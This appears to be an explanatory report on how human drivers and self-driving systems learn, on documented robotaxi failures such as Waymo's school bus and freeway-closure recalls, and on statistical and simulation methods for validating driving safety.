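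### When practising danger backfires

Recordings of normal driving don't show how to control a skid. Drivers can practice this on a closed track, but those who learn to recover from a skid may also conclude that skids are nothing to fear.

After Norway required new drivers to take a course in driving on slippery roads, young men's crash risk rose, according to a 1988 evaluation by Alf Glad. In a Swedish experiment of the 1990s, Nils Petter Gregersen had some learners practise braking and steering on a slippery surface and taught others that their skill might not be enough in such conditions. The learners who had practised rated their skill more highly than the others did but performed no better. Not every skid course has led to more crashes, and the TRL study that allowed for distance driven found no evidence that confident new drivers crashed more than others. Confidence is therefore a plausible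 but unproven explanation for the Norwegian result.

Simons-Morton and Ehsani give a similar warning about car control in general. Learners need this skill, but a course that dwells on it may lead them to think that safety depends on handling the car well instead of on attention and self-control.

The simulator experiment with errors had the opposite effect on confidence, perhaps because participants learned what they could not do. In another simulator programme, young men who experienced repeated collisions came to view speeding less favourably, while the attitudes of untrained young men did not change. Simulated emergencies may be useful because they teach drivers how easily an emergency goes wrong, so that they avoid real ones.

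A self-driving system can make a mistake comparable to a human driver's overconfidence. If a policy trains on many successful escapes without a penalty for getting into danger, it may learn to pass a parked van quickly and rely on a swerve. Its score has to reflect the risk it took as well as whether it escaped.

### How caution wears off

Drivers who know about a danger can still come to ignore it. In a 2004 study of risky choices by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, some people read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others drew outcomes from each option as often as they liked before choosing. People who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who relied on their own draws chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

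Small samples account for much of this. Suppose somebody steps out one time in 1,000 when a driver passes a parked van. After passing 500 vans, about 61% of drivers will never have seen it happen. About 30% will have seen it once, which makes it look twice as common as it is, and 9% will have seen it more often. The average rate across all drivers is still about 1 in 1,000, but most drivers have seen nothing that would make them slow down.

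People also tend to give more weight to recent experience. If a driver in effect remembers only the last 100 vans, there is a 90% chance that none of those memories includes someone stepping out. Driving past thousands more vans doesn't help, because each new pass replaces an older one in memory.

In the psychologist Ray Fuller's account from the 1980s, a driver who sees a possible threat can slow down in advance or wait until the threat becomes real. Slowing down always takes a little time, while waiting is nearly always harmless and gets the driver there sooner. Each uneventful trip therefore reinforces waiting, until the driver loses the habit of slowing down in advance. Simons-Morton and Ehsani similarly think that practice may produce complacency instead of expertise if it is mere repetition. Drivers often make mistakes without a crash or any other event that would alert them.

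Uneventful driving can make a careful new driver less cautious, which is worse than teaching them nothing about danger, even as they improve in most other respects. The fall in crash rates over the first months shows that the improvement usually outweighs the loss of caution, at least at first, but crash rates alone can't show how much caution drivers have lost.

If the experts in a set of recordings have gradually stopped slowing down for parked vans, an imitation learning policy that copies them faithfully will not slow down either. Recordings from new drivers would show more caution in some places but much worse driving overall. Reinforcement learning can reproduce Fuller's pattern directly if it rewards progress on every trip and people rarely step into the road in the simulator.

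### Under a hundred hours

The claim that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours is true if learning to drive means getting a licence. The 90 learners studied by Ehsani and colleagues averaged 48 hours of driving, and they drove safely, with nine crashes in total. At the rate found in the 100-Car study, a driver would have slightly less than one near-crash in 48 hours. Once licensed, however, these learners entered the most dangerous months of their driving lives.

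A more generous reading of the claim also counts the first months of driving alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani find that drivers learn fastest in their first 1,000 miles or six months of independent driving, then improve more slowly for years. At the Virginia teenagers' average speed, 1,000 miles takes about 37 hours, which brings the total to 85 hours with supervised practice. People may therefore do their fastest learning in under 100 hours.

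Those first 1,000 unsupervised miles are much less safe than the supervised ones, though. If supervised learners have near-crashes at the 100-Car rate of one per 2,600 miles, an eightfold increase means about three in those 1,000 miles. This rough estimate suggests that new drivers improve fastest when they are meeting a good deal of danger. They don't usually need a crash to improve, since 54 of the 82 teenagers had no crash in their first year that damaged property or was serious enough to report.

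Even under supervision, a human learner does more than copy. The learner steers, makes mistakes, and sees and feels the results, with an adult there to correct them or grab the wheel. Kelly and colleagues' version of DAgger is much closer to this than behaviour cloning is.

People also have many years of other experience before they start driving. They have crossed roads, ridden bicycles, fallen over and chased balls. They know that someone can stand unseen behind a van, that children are impulsive and that a heavy object is hard to stop. A count of driving hours leaves all of this out. A fair comparison would match those hours with the final stage of training for a system that had already learned about people and objects elsewhere. Developers try to build such systems with vision-language driving models.

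Finally, people can learn from warnings, such as the one about parked vehicles in the Highway Code. The Californian trial suggests that even eight minutes of instruction could prevent some crashes, but only among men, and it may have no effect at all. People also find it hard to keep acting on most warnings when nothing happens, as Fuller's account predicts.

According to the RAC Foundation, new drivers need a lot of driving alone to become safe, but the more they drive while they are new, the greater the danger. Every new driver has to go through this separately, whereas a company can update its whole fleet's software with what it learns from one car's near-crash, provided that it notices the event and successfully trains the policy on it.

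## Failures of driverless fleets in uncommon road situations

In November 2025 Waymo updated its whole fleet to stop its cars from driving past school buses while children were getting on and off, but some cars kept doing it. A fleet-wide update helps only if engineers have found the right cause, and the public record suggests that finding it is often difficult.

Much of the evidence on causes comes from the recall reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may go. In the report, the company describes what the cars did and sometimes which part of the software was at fault, but it seldom mentions training data. These reports can therefore show that a system recognised a danger and responded too weakly, or that a design choice turned out badly, but they can rarely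 show that training examples were missing.

### Tempe, San Francisco and a pickup towed backwards

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software never correctly predicted her path. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking at false alarms.

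The board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. The software contributed to the death largely because of design choices. More recordings might have helped it classify a person with a bicycle but would not have removed the one-second delay.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after minor crashes, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it is safe only if the software has first confirmed that nobody is under the car.

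Two months later in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and within minutes a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 444 cars in early 2024 and said the software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Of all these cases, this one looks most like a gap in the training data, though Waymo didn't say whether its data had included any vehicles towed this way. The second crash also illustrates that cars in a fleet tend to make the same mistake in the same place because they run the same software.

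### School buses

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after one in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus, close to children getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars. Engineers had designed the system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

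In these cases the cars had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop, so a lack of school bus examples probably did not cause the failures. The rule about priority vehicles was a design choice that did not produce this behaviour until another part of the software changed.

Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. On 1 December, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January.

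One of the later violations had a different immediate cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The design apparently allowed one wrong answer to set the car moving. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

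In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened afterwards. The violations continued at least into January. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The correction may have removed only one of several causes.

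### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but kept driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, a car with the defect may slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping.

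The software had recognised a possible danger but responded too weakly, and the report leaves the cause field blank. The software may have underestimated the depth of the water, or treated stopping on a fast road as the greater risk. Training on recordings of safe driving could also produce this behaviour. Careful drivers slow down and drive through shallow water but turn back from deep water, so their recordings would contain many successful crossings and no examples of a car that floats or stalls.

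On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy. The restrictions make the cars encounter floods less often but don't improve how they respond to them.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into lanes or ramps that were closed:

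| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | A car passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered a construction zone |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 cars | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October – 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |

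The spring incidents led to a recall of 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. For the Bay Area cars, Waymo reports that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A system with the second fault may detect a row of cones correctly and still drive between them because it treats something in the open lane as more dangerous. The report doesn't identify the other hazards or how many cars had each problem.

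Waymo's June update was meant to correct both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and Waymo gave remote staff more scope to help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly drove on the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after the May incidents (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

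Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents. It attributed them to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This explanation leaves the cause unclear. The June update may have worked only for closures similar to those in the spring, or the autumn failures may have had a different cause.

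### People out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a crash at a junction where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the filing. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

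The car had recognised and obeyed a fairly unusual signal. It failed when the officer disappeared from view, which suggests that the software dropped the instruction too soon. The published accounts don't show whether engineers had set a time limit, or whether a learned part of the system had been trained on few examples of an officer hidden halfway through a signal. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

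The child whom a Waymo car struck in Santa Monica in January had also been hidden, behind an SUV. Waymo said that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car hit her at under 6 mph, whereas its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only what happened after she appeared, but NHTSA is also investigating what the car was doing before then, near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

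The approach speed mattered a great deal. Braking removes the same amount of speed squared over a given distance, so a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph could have stopped completely in that distance from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

If the car had approached about 1 mph slower and braked the same way from the same point, it might have avoided hitting the child, though the child would also have been in a slightly different place when the car arrived. Waymo's figures don't show whether a careful driver would have chosen 17 mph there. NHTSA has not announced a finding, so it is too early to attribute the collision to a defect.

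### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's driverless record is shorter and much harder to interpret. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on NHTSA's crash data, counts eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, in the two months after public rides began in September. Four happened in driverless service in Austin, in car parks or at tight junctions, all below 5 mph and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, one at 53 mph on a freeway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the descriptions of those four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the situations were unusual or what the software did. A crash rate also can't be calculated without mileage.

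NHTSA is separately reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. The petition relies on a few reports and videos, and NHTSA has not decided whether to open a full investigation.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 cars in 2025 after its software wrongly predicted another vehicle's path. Later that year it recalled 332 more because they could stop facing the wrong way. Waymo has more cases here than the other companies partly because it has far more driverless cars on the road and its reports are more detailed. Readers therefore can't reliably judge which company's cars are safest by counting known failures.

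### A low crash rate and repeated failures

Despite these failures, fleet-wide comparisons strongly favour Waymo over human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries per mile and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than expected for human drivers.

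By August 2026, Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles. In its most recent figure, from September, the company reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Waymo produced or helped to produce all of these comparisons. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. That supports the trend but doesn't independently confirm the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Still, a method based on crashes and another based on claims both found large reductions, so a quirk of either method is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

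Most of the failures described here hardly affect such figures because they didn't cause a crash. A car that illegally passes a school bus adds nothing to the crash rate unless it hits someone. Large fleets also meet uncommon situations often. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week. If they had 2,000 encounters a week and behaved correctly in 99.9% of them, they would still illegally pass about two buses a week.

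Even when unusual scenes do lead to crashes, an average can conceal them. Let s be the share of miles driven in unusual scenes, a the system's crash rate relative to human drivers in ordinary driving, and b its relative rate in unusual scenes. If human drivers crash equally often in both, the overall relative rate is

(1 − s) · a + s · b

Suppose unusual scenes make up 0.1% of miles, and the system crashes a fifth as often as people in ordinary driving but ten times as often in unusual scenes. Its overall crash rate would be 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.21 times the human rate. The fleet would have 79% fewer crashes than human drivers, and making it as good in unusual scenes as in ordinary ones would increase that reduction only to 80%.

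In this example the fleet still prevents far more crashes than it causes, which is a strong argument for letting it drive. But the remaining danger falls on particular people, such as road workers and children near school buses. The average number of crashes also doesn't show how bad the next one could be. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several workers, and several cars may enter the same lane because they share software. California based its ban on this possible harm, since the November freeway incidents had injured nobody.

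Past averages also apply only to the conditions in which they were measured. Kusano and colleagues' comparison covered surface streets, so it gives no evidence about freeway construction zones. When Waymo keeps its cars off flooded roads and freeways, its crash rate may fall even if the software handles them no better. No one can lower the human average in the same way. Even 200 million miles is a small sample for comparing deaths, because human drivers cause fewer than two per 100 million miles.

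### Familiar things in new combinations

A Chinese commentary on the recalls, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), argues that floods, roadworks and school buses must already have been in the training system. It suggests that failures come from new combinations of familiar things, such as a known type of closure with a different speed, traffic flow or temporary sign.

Waymo certainly had recordings of some of these things, since its public dataset of rare scenes includes roadworks and floods. But a fleet can record many examples of a category without recording every form it takes. Suppose freeway closures vary in four ways, in their cones, signs, nearby traffic and lighting, with ten equally likely possibilities for each. A fleet that recorded 5,000 closures would have about 500 examples of each possibility, but about 61% of the 10,000 possible combinations would not appear in its recordings.

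A policy may not need training on every combination, since Zheng and colleagues' policy apparently combined skills it had learned separately. However, they did not test whether a policy can choose correctly between two dangers.

The objection fits the case of the hidden officer, where the car handled the hand signal but not the signal followed by an obstruction. It also fits the Bay Area closures if the software did rank another hazard above the cones. The school bus fault came from a new combination of an old rule and a new prediction method within the software. The objection fits the Phoenix closures less well, because those cars drove past signs for planned roadworks, which may have been a simpler failure of recognition.

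When a self-driving system misjudges which of two hazards is more important to avoid, the error is especially hard to correct with more recordings of ordinary driving. A careful driver who sees a lane closure early changes lanes long before having to choose between the cones and a hazard in the open lane, so the recordings show that the driver avoided both, but not which one mattered more. Developers can create such conflicts in simulation, for instance with the Waymo World Model, but they still have to decide how the car should respond.

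Correcting one failure can also cause another. A car trained heavily on freeway closures might, for example, start braking for harmless cones beside an open lane, where drivers behind it don't expect to stop. DoNews describes research on this "seesaw effect", in which training makes a system safer in some scenes and less safe in others, by a group including Shuo Feng, co-author of the curse-of-rarity theorem. The group's remedy is to train on the most useful failures instead of as many as possible.

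## Testing a driving system when ordinary test miles are uneventful

A developer who fixes a fault has to check that the car hasn't become worse in other situations. Driving more test miles is a slow way to find out, because nearly all of them pass without incident whether the car is safer or more dangerous. Developers therefore also simulate traffic with more frequent dangerous events and test their cars against known dangers.

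### Three divided by the death rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. If a fleet's true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is about e^(−Fn). By convention, researchers rule out a value of F with 95% confidence once it would have given a record this good no more than a 5% chance:

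e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/F ≈ 3/F

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The full-year rate may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. The safer human drivers become, the farther a fleet has to drive to show that it matches them.

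Fleets are now much larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the total would have passed 294 million in August.

But that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and the national rate counts every death, regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the others. Reaching the same level of confidence takes 465 million miles with one death and 617 million with two.

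The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo. It includes motorcycles and rural highways, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Kalra and Paddock used it because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere.

To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which it would be involved in about 96 deaths. If its true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. That would take more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week. If its death rate is only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion miles.

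A fleet with a larger safety advantage over human drivers could demonstrate it in fewer miles. If its true death rate were 80% below the current human rate, it would have about an 87% chance of driving 617 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that it was safer.

Injuries and crashes are common enough to test for now. Using 2013 rates, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a system would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, as evidence that it does no worse than human drivers. Waymo's figures through June 2026 imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

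Researchers outside the company also find an advantage. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

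None of this evidence was available before the cars went into service. Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could demonstrate safety by test driving before releasing its cars to the public. A company still can't do this for deaths, because it would need hundreds of millions of miles, which are practical only for a fleet that is already carrying passengers.

### Adding miles across software versions

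Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that all test miles should be added into one total. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he points out that every software update or change in the roads and traffic may invalidate earlier experience.

Suppose a company updates its driving software every week and its fleet drives 4 million miles a week. If a week passes without a death, the company can be 95% confident only that the new version's death rate is below 75 per 100 million miles, more than 70 times the human rate. Even if the update had made the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers, there would be a 66% chance of a week without a death.

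Adding the weeks together solves the problem only if no update makes the cars more dangerous. Updates sometimes do, as did the one behind Waymo's school bus violations. Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, however, because most of the software usually stays the same. A developer could give the earlier miles less weight, but choosing the weight requires a judgement about how much the update changed, which can't be made from the miles themselves.

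Koopman also objects that human crash rates vary greatly with conditions, so a company can make its cars look good by comparing them with a high human rate.

### Making rare events common

In simulation, a developer can test each new version separately, but measuring the risk of a rare crash still takes a great many drives. If a crash happens in one simulated drive in a million, estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, and therefore about 100 million drives.

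*Importance sampling* reduces this number. The developer changes the simulated traffic so that the crash happens more often, then corrects for the change when counting. Suppose the altered traffic produces the crash once in 100 drives. Each crash then counts for

(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/10,000

of a crash. In 10,000 drives there will be about 100 crashes, which count as 0.01 of a crash. Dividing by 10,000 drives gives one in a million, the correct probability, with the same 10% precision as before and a ten-thousandth of the work.

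This is the ideal case, in which the developer already knows how to provoke the crash and every crash has the same weight. Suppose the car has another weakness that also causes one crash in a million drives in normal traffic, but only one in 100 million in the altered traffic. Each such crash would count as 100 crashes, so the estimate would be right on average. But 10,000 drives will almost certainly miss it, and the developer will underestimate the risk by half without any sign of the error.

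### Six vehicles on Interstate 80

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to whole driving policies. It simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test. Neural networks drove the other vehicles. They were trained on recordings of real traffic with MGAIL, the imitation method that Lu and colleagues later compared with BC-SAC.

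The software searched for dangerous traffic in rounds:

1. It simulated a batch of drives, choosing the other vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds at random, along with 404 numbers that governed their driving style.
2. It picked out the most dangerous drives, such as the worst 1%, according to how close in time the car came to a collision.
3. It shifted the random choices towards those that had produced the dangerous drives.
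4. It repeated the process with the new settings, within limits that kept the other drivers reasonably human.

The search needs no knowledge of how the car under test works. O'Kelly and colleagues tried it on one driving policy that relied mainly on lidar and another that also used camera images. The resulting traffic boxed the car in, and vehicles behind it drove about 20% faster.

In the reported experiments, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, but the gain in precision was smaller. The table gives estimates of dangerous events per million drives, with standard errors. The two policies had different thresholds for danger, so the estimates can't be used to tell which was safer.

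| Policy under test | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling | Extra drives used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar, 50,000 drives | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 | 20,000 |
| Lidar, 100,000 drives | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 | 500,000 |

For the camera policy, ordinary simulation would have needed about six times as many drives to be equally precise, so the search was well worth running. For the lidar policy, the factor was only about 2.5, and using the 500,000 search drives for ordinary simulation instead would have given a better estimate. However, the researchers also used the lidar policy to work out good settings for the search.

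The simulator also ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. Combined with importance sampling, this made testing 10 to 300 times faster per processor than real driving.

How the software measured danger also affected which crashes the search found. It measured the time to a collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes, so the search produced many sideswipes.

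### Dense reinforcement learning

The gains fall far short of 10,000 partly because weights multiply. If the altered traffic makes 20 unusual choices during a drive, and each doubles or halves the drive's weight, the final weight could range from about a millionth to about a million. A few heavily weighted drives then dominate the average. Liu and Feng warn that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes for this reason, and that many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

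Dense reinforcement learning trains simulated drivers to provoke the car under test, but only at moments when a provocation could matter. Training removes the uneventful moments from each drive and joins up the critical ones, so the network learns only from those. The simulated drivers behave normally the rest of the time. If they change their behaviour at only three moments, and each time take a dangerous action that has been made ten times as likely as normal, the drive has a weight of 1/1,000 however long it lasts.

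Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They ran a real automated car among simulated vehicles on a highway test track and an urban one. They report that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than it would have been in normal traffic.

That is a far greater gain than O'Kelly and colleagues', and it makes testing each software version look practical. But both methods estimate the crash rate in a model of traffic. If the model's drivers cut in front of other cars half as often as real drivers do, the estimate can be wrong however fast the test runs. A simulated vehicle also can't show whether the car's sensors would have detected a real vehicle.

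### Replaying fatal crashes

Another way to test a driving system is to put it into simulations of real fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes from the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In the simulations, the automated system replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move.

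In 16 such conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 crashes. NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, prevented 10, made 5 less severe and had no effect on the last one. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% overall, compared with 84% for NIEON, and left less risk than NIEON in every case.

NIEON is a demanding standard, because no human driver is attentive all the time. But the test used only 16 crashes. If they were a random sample of similar conflicts, preventing 12 of them would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%. The researchers also work for the company whose system they tested.

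The test covers less than its results may suggest. Each simulation began with a conflict already under way, so the test measured how well the system responded to conflicts but not how well it avoided them, for example by slowing down beside a parked van. The test also used crashes in which people had failed, so it can't reveal failures that people seldom have, such as driving off with someone trapped under the car.

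### A model of an attentive driver

NIEON was designed mainly to predict when a person would react. In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which also models whether a driver would brake, swerve or do both (Waymo, 2026). Waymo uses ReD to judge how well its own system avoids crashes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, presents the research behind ReD, which Waymo did with Delft University of Technology.

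*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress, stay in lane and not hit anything. The model simulates many paths that another vehicle might take, at first giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. It then checks its current plan against these paths. When the predicted outcomes are bad, "surprise" builds up, and the model makes a new plan only after the total passes a threshold.

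In one run, the simulated driver was travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car braked hard. The simulated driver's response time was 1.4 seconds: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise for a new plan, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake.

Schumann and colleagues note that recordings of human driving contain too few emergencies to show how people behave in them, a gap that also affects driving policies. Although a model trained purely on such recordings would be simpler to build, they adjusted theirs by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, one where a car ahead brakes and one where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tried it with the same settings in a third, where a car turns into the driver's path at a junction.

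The oncoming-car test shows how low a human standard can be. In a British driving simulator, 21 or 22 people faced each of three versions. Most escaped when the car crossed their lane at a steep angle or only partly entered it, but most crashed when it came straight at them at a moderate angle. The model usually crashed in that version too, in 82% of its runs. It predicted that the other driver would return to the proper lane and did not find a safe way out in time. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of runs.

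Part of the human failure therefore seems to come from limited planning under pressure, a limit that a computer need not share. If regulators required a car only to match this model, it could pass this test while crashing four times out of five. The model is more useful for showing which crashes a person could have avoided, since a self-driving car should avoid those too.

It's also debatable which human the model should represent. Each person went through three encounters at the junction, but Schumann and colleagues used only the first because people began to anticipate the danger after that. The model therefore represents people taken by surprise, and a professional driver who expects trouble at every junction might do much better.

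Waymo says that ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. That would help in judging a case like the Santa Monica collision, where the car's speed before the child appeared may have mattered most. The three published situations don't test this, because each begins with another vehicle's sudden or unlawful move. An earlier model that the work builds on did deal with blocked views.

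Waymo says ReD is fully automated and could run on thousands of scenarios without hand-written rules. But in the published version, the researchers specified the relevant traffic norms separately for each situation. They say a general version is feasible but would take more computing. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use and is working with regulators and the standards body SAE on how to apply such models.

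### What regulators ask for

Regulators already use simpler models of this kind. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, was the UN's first binding set of rules for cars that take over the driving in motorway traffic. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. The regulation models this driver as taking 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then braking at up to 0.774 g. It also requires track tests with a slower vehicle, a vehicle cutting in and a stationary obstacle.

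A fixed delay is easy for an inspector to apply, but how quickly people react depends on the situation. In the British simulator, drivers typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond after the oncoming car began to drift, because at first they could not tell where it was going. A rule written for cut-ins therefore isn't necessarily a fair standard for other dangers.

Fixed track tests are also poorly suited to complex software. O'Kelly and colleagues credit programmes such as Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, with improving airbags and seat belts, but consider a fixed list of tests much less effective for such software. A developer who knows the list can tune a car to pass, much as British learners can practise for the hazard perception test. A car that brakes for a dummy stepping out at a known speed from behind a known obstacle may fail when the dummy steps out from behind a lorry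 instead.

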